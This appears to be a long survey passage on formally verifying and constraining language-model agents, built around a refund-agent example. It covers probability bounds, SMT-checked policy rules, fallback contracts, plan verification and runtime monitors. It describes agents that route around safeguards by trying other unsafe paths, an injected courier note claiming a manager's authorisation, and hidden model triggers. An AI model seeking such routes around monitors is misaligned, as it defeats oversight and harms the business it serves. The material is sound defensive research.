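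These numbers are exact for the reduced process, but only lower bounds for Mistral-7B. If each step drops 20 per cent of the remaining probability, five steps drop 67 per cent, and the missing responses could reverse the comparison. For the same reason, a result of zero doesn't show that the model never produces such text.

The same three researchers later added the missing upper bound in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026). They record how much probability they cut off and add it to the result, much as BEAVER does. They applied this to a very small language model that plans how to manufacture a part. The model's complete input domain is 7,840 possible parts, and every plan must put shaping steps first, then refining steps, then finishing steps.

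A version of the model trained on 15 per cent of the parts got every test part right when it always picked the most likely token. The checker found no wrongly ordered plans for these parts, but it had cut off an average of 9.3 per cent of the probability, which could include wrong plans. Looking for correct plans is more useful, because a lower bound on their probability also limits the probability of all other plans. Spieker and colleagues could prove that correctly ordered plans had a probability of at least 0.9 for 58 per cent of the test parts. Training on 30 per cent of the parts raised this share to 97 per cent, and with 50 per cent the bound held for all 2,744 test parts.

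### From one prompt to many

Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording can change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. To make a claim about many prompts, the shop can describe a distribution of prompts, draw some at random and apply the Clopper-Pearson method to the results.

*Lumos* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which the system answers each sampled prompt and the count of good responses gives a range for the overall success rate. This can't distinguish a model that fails 5 per cent of the time on every prompt from one that always fails on 5 per cent of the prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues distinguish these cases by running BEAVER on each sampled prompt and counting how many are risky. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, 281 of 300 sampled prompts were risky, so with 95 per cent confidence, at least 90 per cent of the prompts in the distribution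 are risky.

The upper end of such a range can be too low, because the range counts open prompts as not risky. For Qwen3-4B, 54 toxicity prompts were risky, which gives a range of 14 to 23 per cent, but another 104 were open, so the true share could be well above 23 per cent. For a claim about safety, the shop should count the prompts with a safe verdict. There were 142, and the same method shows that at least 41 per cent of the distribution is safe.

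Both results apply only to the distribution that supplied the prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues built their distribution by combining base requests with variations of known manipulative instructions, which gave 4,096 to 10,000 prompts per task. These sets are small enough to check every prompt instead of estimating from a sample. At the reported average of 4.7 seconds per code prompt when many run in parallel, BEAVER could check all 4,096 in under six hours. A shop with a few thousand standard messages could also check them all and get a separate verdict for each.

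### When the oracle is wrong

All these methods assume the oracle's labels are correct. Suppose the response "Your money is on its way" has a probability of 0.08 in the refund example, and the oracle only looks for the word "Approved". BEAVER then counts the response as allowed, and the lower bound rises from 0.665 to 0.745. But the response violates the shop's rule, and when it is counted as a violation, the true probability of compliance is at most 0.74. The lower bound is therefore too high for the shop's rule, although it is correct for the oracle's labels, and more computation won't fix this.

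An oracle can also be too strict. In one of Nazeri and colleagues' tests, a response about Wi-Fi hacking counts as harmful if it names any of three tools, one of which is a common package for network programming. This gives a sound lower bound on how often the model mentions the tools, including in harmless sentences. The privacy oracle also doesn't distinguish an address the model memorised from one it guessed from the pattern of the other five.

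For a learned classifier, the result also depends on where the user sets the threshold. In an earlier test with 318 toxicity prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues varied the score at which a response counts as toxic. For Llama-3.1-8B, 243 prompts were risky at a threshold of 0.4 and 201 at 0.8. Both counts are sound, but they use different definitions of a toxic response, so a certificate has to include the threshold.

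Spieker and colleagues tested a model that writes chemical formulas as text, using a chemistry program as the oracle to check whether each formula describes a possible molecule. For the 90 prompts that produced at least one valid molecule, complete formulas had an average probability of 0.248, and valid ones 0.084. An oracle that checked only whether the formula was complete would have accepted about three times as much probability.

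The shop can use the tree to check its oracle, because the tree lists the responses behind the bounds and their probabilities. In the refund example, a clerk who reads the two finished responses has checked the labels for 84.5 per cent of the probability. The clerk would have to read far more if the model spread its answers over thousands of wordings.

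## Proving limits on an agent's actions

A verifier can't yet cover a whole set of customer messages for a full-sized language model, and a bound for one prompt still leaves room for some forbidden approvals. The shop can avoid both problems by leaving the model unverified and proving instead that the rule layer, which every payment request has to pass, never admits a forbidden one. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends this approach, on the grounds that nobody can predict a language model's decisions in advance. (AWS is Amazon's cloud division.)

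### From refund rules to a formula

Suppose each payment request has four fields: the amount a in dollars, the age d of the purchase in days, and two yes-or-no fields, c for a clerk's approval and g for a customer with gold status. The software pays if at least one of these rules allows it:

1. The amount is below 500 dollars.
2. The purchase is less than 90 days old.
3. A clerk has approved the refund.
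4. The customer has gold status and the amount is at most 1,000 dollars.

The first three rules express the shop's requirement, and the marketing department added the fourth later. To find out whether the requirement still holds, an SMT solver looks for a request that the rules allow and the requirement forbids:

```
(a < 500 or d < 90 or c or (g and a <= 1000))
and a >= 500 and d >= 90 and not c
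```

The second line excludes the first three options, so only the gold rule remains. The solver returns a = 500, d = 90, c false and g true, which is a 500-dollar refund that no clerk has seen, made to a gold customer for a 90-day-old purchase. If the shop deletes the fourth rule, every option in the first line contradicts something in the second. The formula is then unsatisfiable, which proves that no large refund on an old purchase gets through without a clerk seeing it.

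This proof covers every combination of values in the four fields. It sets no upper limit on the amount, so the certificate would still apply if the shop raised its limit to 2,000 dollars.

In the worst case, questions about rules can be as hard as questions about ReLU networks, but this formula has only a few conditions. The solver also finishes before the agent starts. During a run, the software only inserts the actual values into the rules and evaluates them. Amazon reports that this takes milliseconds on its own platform.

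The shop could also write its requirement as a prohibition. In Cedar, a rule language that AWS developed, each rule permits or forbids something, and a prohibition overrides every permission. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits. Brooker (2026), an engineer at AWS, shows a Cedar rule that permits a refund tool only for amounts under 500 dollars. If the shop forbade large, old refunds without a clerk's approval, the requirement would still hold whatever permissions the marketing department added.

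However, prohibitions can block too much. In an AWS example, one rule permits refunds below 100 dollars for gold customers, but another forbids refunds below 500 dollars for gold and platinum customers, so the permission never has any effect. A solver detects this by searching for a request that the first rule permits and the second doesn't forbid, and finding none.

### What Google and AWS verify

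Google's Common Expression Language (CEL) is another language for such rules, including rules about which programs may run on a company's servers. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduced a verifier for it in August. The verifier translates a policy into a formula for the SMT solver Z3. Policy writers state their assumptions about a request and the result the policy must return under them. For the shop, the assumptions would be a large amount, an old purchase and no approval, and the policy would have to deny the request.

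Google's example has the same fault as the shop's gold rule. The policy should refuse every program backed by neither an approval nor an administrator, but its first condition lets any privileged program access the production servers. The verifier returns a request that gets through because of this condition.

The verifier can also check whether a rewritten policy means the same as the original. Suppose the original rule opens ports 80 and 443 on production servers only, and a coding agent shortens it to "production and port 80, or port 443". Since "and" binds more tightly than "or", the new version also opens port 443 on every other server, and the verifier reports this. The shop could run the same comparison whenever a language model rewrites its rules.

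A proof from this verifier covers the text of the policy for all values of its inputs, but not functions that the policy calls and the verifier has no description of. If the shop's rule called a custom function to decide whether a purchase is old, and the result depended on that function, the verifier would return "inconclusive". The verifier also limits how deeply it analyzes nested data such as lists of lists. Google promises that every violation the verifier reports is real, which rules out false alarms but not a false "verified". A false "verified" would be worse for the shop, and ruling it out would require a separate argument that the translation into Z3 is correct.

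AWS applies Cedar at a gateway between the agent and its tools. When a company adds rules to the gateway, a solver checks for rules that permit nothing, rules that permit everything, and rules that conflict. It can also compare an old and a new set of rules. In one of AWS's examples, the old rule forbids discounts on limited-edition products, and the new version adds a condition that limits the ban to orders of more than 200 items. The analysis reports that the new rules are more permissive, although the longer rule looks stricter. For example, they now permit a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items.

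AWS Greenlight, available as a preview since the start of December 2026, uses a language model to draft rules for agents from a company's procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls (Help Net Security, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, 2026). Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and any path to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change to the rules, a team can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block. Greenlight then enforces the approved rules at AWS's gateway or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents.

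Greenlight also proposes rules based on the agent's past actions. If the shop's agent had been mistakenly paying large refunds on old orders for months without anyone noticing, a proposed rule could permit those refunds, so someone who knows the requirement has to review each proposal.

Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* reports that Greenlight returns a counterexample if it finds a way to break a rule, and otherwise a proof. Bice, who presented the service for AWS, said that the proof holds only for the rules and system that the customer has specified and modelled, so it doesn't establish that the customer chose the right rules.

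### Letting a model write the rules

Conflict checks can't show whether a set of rules does what the shop wants. To check that, the solver needs a separate statement of the shop's intentions. In *AUTOCEDAR*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) build such a statement before a language model writes the policy. The statement consists of *floors*, which are requests the policy must allow, and *ceilings*, which limit what it may allow.

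Suppose the shop's instructions allow the agent to refund less than 500 dollars within 90 days, and forbid it to refund 500 dollars or more after 90 or more days without a clerk. The floor is a < 500 and d < 90. The ceiling is a < 500 or d < 90 or c. The instructions leave some requests open, such as 300 dollars after 200 days, and the policy may allow or refuse these. The table shows the results a solver would give for three candidate policies.

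| The policy allows | Floor | Ceiling | Request returned | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | broken | holds | 20 dollars, 10 days | loosen |
| amounts up to and including 500 dollars | holds | broken | 500 dollars, 90 days, no clerk | tighten |
| amounts below 500 dollars | holds | holds | none | none |

A policy that refuses everything would satisfy the shop's original requirement, but the floor rules it out. After each failure, the model receives the counterexample and the direction of the repair and tries again, but it can't change the floors or ceilings.

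AutoCedar calculates the floors and ceilings from small pieces of material, such as the name of one field or the condition that one sentence expresses. A reviewer, who can be a person or another language model, approves these pieces. If the instructions don't make clear whether a list of permitted cases is complete, AutoCedar prompts the reviewer to clarify.

AutoCedar produced a passing policy for all 221 tasks that came with ready-made floors and ceilings. A harder test, of whether the system also gets the intentions right, used 200 cases with independently prepared reference policies. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases (89 per cent), compared with 132 (66 per cent) for the same model without the verifier and the review steps.

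The gap was wider for 316 individual requests from healthcare, education and conference management. AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270 of them, and its policies decided 268 correctly. Direct generation could express 253, but its policies decided only 109 correctly.

The remaining errors can be serious, because a policy can pass every check against a target that is wrong. In one of Vatsa and colleagues' examples, members of a band are allowed to download the band's album. If the vocabulary only records that somebody has the role "band member", the policy lets members of any band download it. Later checks can't detect this error because they all use the same vocabulary. Similarly, a shop that only records whether somebody is a buyer could refund one customer's order to another.

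The target also covers only actions that the instructions mention. If they don't mention store credit, Cedar denies it by default, but no check would flag a rule permitting it if the model wrote one.

### A fallback for every model call

A policy can refuse a forbidden payment, but it doesn't tell the agent what to do instead. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, give every call to a language model a *contract*, which is a formal condition on its output, and a *fallback*, which is a short program that needs no model. For the refund agent, the contract could require that any proposed payment satisfies the shop's rules, and the fallback could send the request to a clerk. Each call then works like this:

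1. The software writes a prompt and runs the model.
2. A checker tests whether the output satisfies the contract. If it does, the software returns the output.
3. If it doesn't, the software tells the model which conditions failed and runs it again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
4. If every attempt fails, the software runs the fallback and returns its result.

Every output the software returns has either passed the checker or come from the fallback. A verifier proves beforehand that the fallback always satisfies the contract. In both cases the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it holds even for a badly trained model, and the shop could retrain the model without renewing the certificate.

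In the earlier BEAVER example, the agent had a probability of at least 0.18 of writing a forbidden approval. With this wrapper, the probability of returning one is 0, provided the checker recognises it. But the fallback replaces the model's answer when all attempts fail. If each of three attempts independently breaks the contract with probability 0.2, this happens for 0.8 per cent of requests. If the probability is 0.7, it happens for 34 per cent, and a clerk handles those requests.

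SEVerA also has a language model write the program that contains these calls. The program is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, which relies only on the contracts and not on how the models work internally. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' examples, the task is to find a formula that fits some measurements. The formula must give at least x^0.8 for inputs x from 0 to 1, and at least the square root of x for larger inputs. The program returns a·x^d, and two small neural networks supply a and d. Their contracts keep a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8, and the fallback moves any value outside these ranges to the nearest limit.

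The verifier can now prove the requirement without knowing a or d. For x up to 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger result, so x^d is at least x^0.8. For x above 1, a larger exponent gives a larger result, so x^d is at least x^0.5, the square root. Multiplying x^d by a number of at least 1 can't make it smaller. Training can therefore adjust a and d freely within their allowed ranges. It produced a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, which is very close to the square root of 1.23x, the formula that generated the measurements.

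Training matters for language models too, because a wrapper that always uses its fallback satisfies the contract but is no better than a program without a model. Banerjee and colleagues therefore reward the model for passing the checker as well as for completing the task. They tested an agent using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. It had no violations and passed 52.6 per cent of the tasks. Another system that enforces rules scored lower, even with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5.

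In these airline tasks, the contract applies to each tool call together with the calls before it. In an earlier version of *SEVerA*, Banerjee, Xu and Singh explain that the checker translates the airline's rules into temporal logic and uses an SMT solver to check each proposed call. SEVerA's guarantee assumes, without verifying, that this checker is correct and that the descriptions of all the program's other functions are accurate.

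### Checking the plan before the first call

A fallback intervenes at one call, when earlier calls may already have put the agent in a position from which it can't finish the task properly. He and colleagues try to prevent this with Soteria, which verifies the agent's whole plan first. Suppose the language model proposes this plan for a refund:

1. Look up the order and calculate its age d.
2. If d < 90, pay the amount and stop.
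3. If d > 90, send the request to a clerk and stop.

Soteria translates the plan into Dafny and checks three things:

- **Does every call meet its tool's conditions?** The payment tool requires a small amount, a recent purchase or an approval. In step 2, the verifier knows that d < 90, so the payment is allowed.
- **Can the plan get stuck?** It can, because neither condition covers a purchase that is exactly 90 days old.
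- **Does every path obey the rules about the order of calls?** The shop requires an identity check before any payment, and the plan doesn't include one.

The model receives these errors and revises the plan, up to eight times. To keep plans short, Soteria has a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures, such as cancelling a booking. A larger plan can use each sub-plan like a single tool. In one test, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with this library, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

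The agent may still depart from its plan, and some plans never pass verification. A monitor therefore checks each tool call against the rules just before the software executes it. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for the remaining steps and look for another way to finish.

The monitor accounts for the lack of violations. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, an agent committed 13 violations with an unverified plan and 12 with verified plans and sub-plans. Adding the monitor reduced this to zero, because it blocks any call that would break a formal rule. He and colleagues spent a few hours per benchmark writing 24 to 41 rules, and corrected some of them while auditing the results. The count would not include violations of a policy that nobody had formalised.

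### What blocking costs

Blocking a call prevents harm but leaves the customer's request unresolved. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, promoted Greenlight with a calculation about repeated errors. If an agent makes a mistake in 0.1 per cent of its steps, it completes 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time (Garman said 35). A rule layer improves this rate only if the agent recovers after each blocked call, and it does not catch mistakes that break no rule.

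The most striking evidence of this drawback in the survey by Dantas and colleagues comes from a study of agents that handle transactions. The safeguards blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the *verifier tax* and note that the finding rests on a single study.

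Averaged over four models and three benchmarks, Soteria completed 46.9 per cent of tasks without a violation. The best alternative for each combination of model and benchmark averaged 27.5 per cent, so Soteria's rate was 1.7 times as high. The table shows the models with which Soteria had its highest and lowest average success. The two monitors in the fourth column, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, check rules during the run but don't verify a plan. Toolathlon consists of long tasks with files and documents.

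| Tasks and model | Completed, no safeguards | Completed without a violation, no safeguards | Same, better of two monitors | Same, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Airline, GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Retail, Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 37.7% | 90.4% |
| Retail, GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.3% | 35.1% |
| Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |
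| Toolathlon, GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 11.6% |

Unlike the agent in the survey's study, Soteria's agent has a plan to return to. On the airline tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, the agent with verified plans completed 62 per cent of tasks both before and after He and colleagues added the monitor. But the share of tasks completed without a violation rose from 38 to 62 per cent, so the agent evidently found permitted ways to finish.

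Soteria's monitor blocks every call that breaks a formalised rule, whereas a probabilistic safeguard can let some through. If a safeguard has a 94 per cent chance of stopping each unsafe attempt, independently of the others, an agent that makes ten such attempts has a 46 per cent chance of getting at least one through. An agent that keeps trying other unsafe routes can therefore defeat a safeguard that would probably stop any single attempt.

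The plan can't explain the whole difference. The two monitors without a verified plan reached 50 to 56 per cent on the airline tasks in the table, far above 5 per cent, so the choice of tasks and models must also matter. He and colleagues didn't test their own monitor without a plan, which would have shown how much the plan contributes.

He and colleagues conclude that agents don't have to trade usefulness for safety. The airline and retail results support this, but the Toolathlon results only partly do. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of Toolathlon tasks completed, with or without violations, fell by more than a third, from 30.2 to 18.6 per cent, although more of the completed tasks were free of violations.

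In airline tasks, Soteria makes a new plan each time the customer writes, which raised the cost per task with Opus 4.6 from 32 to 80 cents. A Toolathlon task needs only one plan, and the cost per task fell from 97 to 43 cents.

AWS's gateway reduces blocked calls in a simpler way, by hiding every tool that the rules would always block. This wouldn't help with the refund tool, which the rules block only for some requests.

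### What the rules can't see

A rule can only test the values it receives. AWS's post contains a pair of rules much like the shop's. One permits refunds below 500 dollars, and the other forbids any refund more than 90 days after the order date. But the order date is an input to the refund tool, and AWS explains that the model fills in the tool's inputs. If the model misreads a date and enters last week for an order from last winter, the 90-day rule won't block the refund, even though the proof about the rules is still correct.

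The shop can prevent this by taking facts from sources that the model can't write to. AWS, for example, takes the customer's status from a login token. For the refund agent, the model could supply only an order number, and the payment software could look up the date and the amount. The software would also have to check that the order belongs to this customer, because otherwise the model could enter the number of somebody else's newer order. The clerk's approval also needs to come from a source that the model can't write to. If the model fills in that field, a customer might get it set to true just by writing "your manager already approved this".

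Soteria can address part of this problem by requiring that a refund amount come from an earlier lookup of the booking, which excludes amounts the model invented. But a value can come from the right record and still be wrong, for example if the model adds the shipping fee twice. Some facts, such as whether the jacket arrived damaged, have no reliable record.

Actions that are each permitted can still cause harm together, such as two payments of 400 dollars on the same old order. Cedar can't prevent this, because it evaluates one request at a time. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a newer language whose rules can refer to the agent's earlier actions. A rule that takes earlier payments on the same order into account would stop the second payment. But the agent could still pay 499 dollars on each of 200 old orders, giving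 away 99,800 dollars without breaking that rule. To prevent this, someone at the shop would have to anticipate the problem and add a daily limit.

The agent may still cause a loss in other ways. AWS's gateway refuses calls to tools that no rule mentions, but it checks only the calls that pass through it. An agent that is allowed to send email can still make false promises in a message. AWS offers a separate product that checks what a model writes against business rules, because its Cedar rules govern only what an agent does.

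A rule layer can't make the agent pay a refund that the shop owes. AutoCedar's floors guarantee that the policy would allow the payment, but the agent still has to request it. Soteria can verify that a plan includes a required later step, such as reading a file again after writing it. Its monitor also checks at the end of the task whether such a step is missing, but blocking calls can't supply a step that the agent skipped.

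## Where the bounded domain fails in open-ended use

A payment request has four fields, so the shop can describe every possible request in one line. It can't describe everything its agent will read and do this way. Customers write whatever they like, suppliers send documents, runs get longer, and the shop's own records contain mistakes. The certificate is still true of the inputs it was proved for, but it may no longer cover what the agent is doing.

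### Too many prompts to try

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^10, or about 10^47, prompts of exactly ten tokens. A computer that tried a billion of them per second would need about 3 × 10^30 years to try them all. Many customer messages are longer than ten tokens, and each extra token multiplies the count by another 50,000.

A black-box verifier only sends prompts to a model and reads the responses, so to be sound it has to try every prompt in the domain before it certifies anything. Suppose it certifies a model after trying all but one. A second model could give the same responses to all the other prompts and break the specification on the missing one, and the verifier would wrongly certify it too. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) gives this lower bound for domains defined only by a maximum length. Choosing prompts at random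 helps little, because a verifier that tries half of all prompts still misses a single bad one half the time.

The second model could realistically exist. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) cites research on hidden triggers that are cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who doesn't know them.

A verifier that reads the weights isn't limited to the bounded domain, because the two models have different weights. This is how bound propagation covers infinitely many refund requests in one calculation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much computation this can save, using a tiny transformer that receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and returns the largest. Trying all 16.8 million inputs takes about 140 trillion (2^47) arithmetic operations. They studied the weights and found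 that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it. A proof that uses this structure only has to consider inputs with at most three different numbers, which takes about 34 million (2^25) operations.

The proof that needs less computation gives a weaker result. The models that Gross and colleagues trained were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs on average, and this proof guarantees 95.31 per cent. A proof with about 2^21 operations guarantees only 70.2 per cent. The guarantees fall because they have to hold even if the parts of a model that nobody can explain combine in the worst possible way. Some of the proofs that need little computation guarantee an accuracy of just three in a million. Gross and colleagues consider this build-up of unexplained errors a key obstacle to compact proofs.

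Reading a model's weights doesn't make verification easy in general. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that checking even simple properties is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers in which each token takes information from exactly one other. The memory needed to solve such problems can grow exponentially with their size. According to the paper, such worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

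Agarwal and colleagues suggest describing the domain by a pattern instead of a length, and replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with a finite number of states. But building the automaton requires the model's output on every text that joins a beginning and an ending, each up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of two tokens for each part, that is about 6 × 10^18 outputs.

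### Text that outsiders add

At each step of an agent's work, the software adds documents, tool results and notes from earlier conversations to its input, and people outside the shop write much of this text. Suppose the shop has bounded the probability of a forbidden approval for the jacket message and its order record. The agent then looks up the delivery, and the courier's note reads "Manager has authorised a full refund". The bound doesn't apply to the new prompt, which includes this note.

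Stored memory makes the problem last longer. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of research on systems that predict the consequences of their actions, describes how errors in observations or memory can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. If the shop's agent saves the courier's claim in the customer's file, it will reread the claim in every later conversation.

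People also change their behaviour once a system is in use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million test miles safely. If other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, those miles become weaker evidence that the car will stay safe. Similarly, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its precautions within a day.

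One reply is to prove something that holds for every prompt, however long and whoever wrote it. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do this with a method called VALID, which keeps a model on its intended topic:

1. A large language model draws a response to the prompt.
2. A small guide model, trained only on texts about the intended topic, computes how probable that response is. It never sees the prompt.
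3. The software returns the response if the large model's probability for it is at most a fixed multiple of the guide's. The multiple grows with the length of the response.
4. Otherwise the software tries again, up to a set number of times, and then abstains.

Suppose the software returns a sentence only if the large model's probability for it is at most 4 times the guide's per token. For a ten-token sentence about refunds, the large model gives each token a probability of 0.1 and the guide gives it 0.05. The ratio is 2 per token, so the software returns the sentence. For a ten-token sentence about tax fraud, the large model again gives each token 0.1, but the guide gives it only 0.01. The ratio is 10, so the software rejects the sentence. A manipulative prompt can change the large model's probabilities but not the guide's, so the software returns the fraud sentence only if the large model's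 probability for the whole sentence is at most 4^10 × 0.01^10, or about 10^-14. No prompt can therefore raise the chance of that sentence appearing above about 10^-14 per attempt.

This limit applies to one sentence, but there are many ways to write about tax fraud. For all forbidden ten-token responses together, the limit is 4^10, or about a million, times the total probability that the guide gives them. If that total is one in a million, the limit is about 1 and guarantees nothing. Nobody can list all forbidden responses, so Emde and colleagues check a sample instead of calculating the total.

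VALID also can't enforce the refund rule. "Your 800-dollar refund is approved" is a normal sentence for a refund agent, and the guide can't check whether it is true because it has no access to the order. For payments, the shop still needs the rule layer, whose proof, like VALID's, doesn't depend on the prompt.

### A thousand steps in a row

An agent with an error rate of 0.1 per cent per step completes 1,000 steps without an error only about 37 per cent of the time, and 5,000 steps less than 1 per cent of the time. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves the general formula, (1 - ε)^N, for the probability of completing N steps without an error when each step has an error probability of ε. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the result. Real agents often violate both assumptions. An agent that misunderstands the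 refund policy will repeat the mistake, and one that notices a wrong order number can look up the correct one.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) recommends splitting a task into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors at each one. If each step is decided by a majority vote of three independent attempts, and each attempt has an error probability of 0.001, the vote is wrong about three times in a million and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without error rises to 99.7 per cent. But if the order record contains a misleading date, all three attempts may misread it the same way, and the vote won't correct the mistake.

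A proof can avoid the multiplication if it establishes an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false. Suppose the shop never wants to refund more than the price of an order. The payment software keeps a running total t for the order and allows a further payment a only if t + a is at most the price. No payment can therefore take the total above the price, regardless of how many payments the language model proposes or how large they are.

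To keep the total below 500 dollars, the shop needs an invariant on the total itself, because a limit of 500 dollars on each payment would still allow two payments of 400 dollars. The software also has to update the total before it considers the next payment. Otherwise, two copies of the agent could read the same total and both payments could pass. *Containment Verification* (2026), which proves limits on an agent's actions at the point where they leave the software, excludes such concurrency effects from its guarantee unless they pass through the verified boundary.

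The invariant also doesn't raise the 37 per cent, because an agent can preserve it by doing nothing for a thousand steps. It does limit the damage when a run goes wrong. Dantas and colleagues found that runtime monitoring was the only approach in their survey with demonstrated use in production, but that its guarantees cover one step or a short horizon. With a suitable invariant, however, one-step checks can cover a run of any length.

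### When the record is wrong

Suppose the shop moves its orders to a new database, and the transfer sets every purchase date to the day of the move. A week later, a customer requests an $800 refund for a coat bought last winter. The rule layer reads the purchase as seven days old and allows the refund. The rule layer's proof is still correct, but it covers only the recorded age of the purchase.

The running software can also differ from the model the verifier analyzed. *Containment Verification* proves its theorem about a mathematical state machine, not about the Python code that runs. It also describes a case in which the verifier accepts the specification and every check passes, although nothing monitors the agent's actions. This can happen when a safety condition holds only because it never applies.

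Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for an imperfect model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 - ε)^n. With one wrong record per thousand payments, the bound is about 37 per cent over a thousand payments. The proof of an invariant still holds for the records after any number of steps, but the assurance that the records match the world weakens with each step. The true probability may be much higher than the bound, since most wrong dates don't lead to a forbidden payment.

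The shop can also build the uncertainty into the proof. If recorded ages may be up to five days off, the rule layer should block large refunds from a recorded age of 85 days instead of 90. Every purchase that is really 90 days old then has a recorded age of at least 85, so the requirement still holds. However, the shop also refuses large refunds on some purchases that are only 80 days old. This works only for errors of limited size. After the database move, a date could be wrong by a year, and the only safe rule based on it would be to send every large refund to a clerk.

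### The verification trilemma

The size of the input domain also plays a part in a general argument against certifying AI systems, which Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, put forward. (This is Ayushi Agarwal, who had no part in the paper on automata.) A system counts as aligned if it meets a stated objective over all possible inputs. Agarwal argues that no procedure for verifying alignment can have all of these properties:

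- It is sound, so it never certifies a misaligned system.
- It is complete, so it certifies every aligned system over the full domain.
- It is tractable, so its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system.

A verifier can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed. SMT solvers can be sound and complete but may take exponentially long. Bound propagation is sound and fast but leaves some true properties unproved. A program that certifies everything is complete and fast, but useless because it also certifies false properties.

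The argument rests on two theorems. The first, a hardness theorem, builds on the NP-completeness of ReLU verification. If P and NP differ, no sound and complete verifier can be fast on every network. For transformers that can run any computer program, the problem is undecidable, so no verifier can answer correctly in every case. The second is a black-box theorem, based on the fact that a fast verifier tries only finitely many inputs. An aligned and a misaligned system can give the same outputs on all of them.

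Agarwal illustrates the black-box theorem with a classifier that takes an input between 0 and 1 and returns 1 if the input exceeds a threshold θ. The classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that tries no input there can't distinguish them. But a verifier that can read θ is sound, complete and fast, because it only has to compare θ with 0.05. The theorem therefore holds only for verifiers that can't use the weights. The trilemma doesn't depend on this theorem, however, because the hardness theorem already rules out having all three properties.

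A bounded domain removes some of the premises and leaves others:

| Premise | On a bounded domain |
|---|---|
| ReLU verification is hard in the worst case | Remains, because the problem is NP-complete even for inputs in a box |
| The model can run any program | Falls away for a model with a fixed context length and finite precision |
| Finitely many tests can't settle alignment | Falls away if the verifier can try the whole domain, but remains for a box of real numbers |
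| The verifier sees only responses | Remains, unless the verifier reads the weights |

The greatest change is that completeness no longer requires the verifier to prove anything about inputs outside the domain. Agarwal warns that making sure the domain covers what the system will receive is harder than the verification itself.

In an experiment with a network of two inputs and 32 ReLUs, interval bounds proved Agarwal's property for boxes covering up to 49 per cent of the intended region, but were inconclusive from 64 per cent upwards. This is weak evidence for the trilemma, because interval bounds are loose. Branch and bound could probably have determined whether the property held on the larger boxes, since the network has only two inputs.

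A related limit affects agents that write programs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads each program and decides whether it may run, and proves that no set of checkable rules can admit every safe program and no unsafe one. Suppose the refund agent writes a script that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and makes a forbidden payment if it finds one. The script is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026.

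A time limit makes it possible to decide whether a script is safe, since the gatekeeper can run the script in isolation until the limit. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than this on every script. A script could run the gatekeeper on its own code, wait for the verdict and do the opposite, so any early verdict would be wrong. Such scripts are rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Among 2.2 million random programs, 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught all the unsafe ones. A rule layer avoids the prediction problem by checking each payment when the script requests it.

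*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a three-way impossibility result similar to Agarwal's. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that any fixed verifier fails to certify some sufficiently complex compliant cases, however much computing power it has. All these results concern verifiers that must handle a whole class of systems, so they don't rule out a proof about one system on one domain.

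### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

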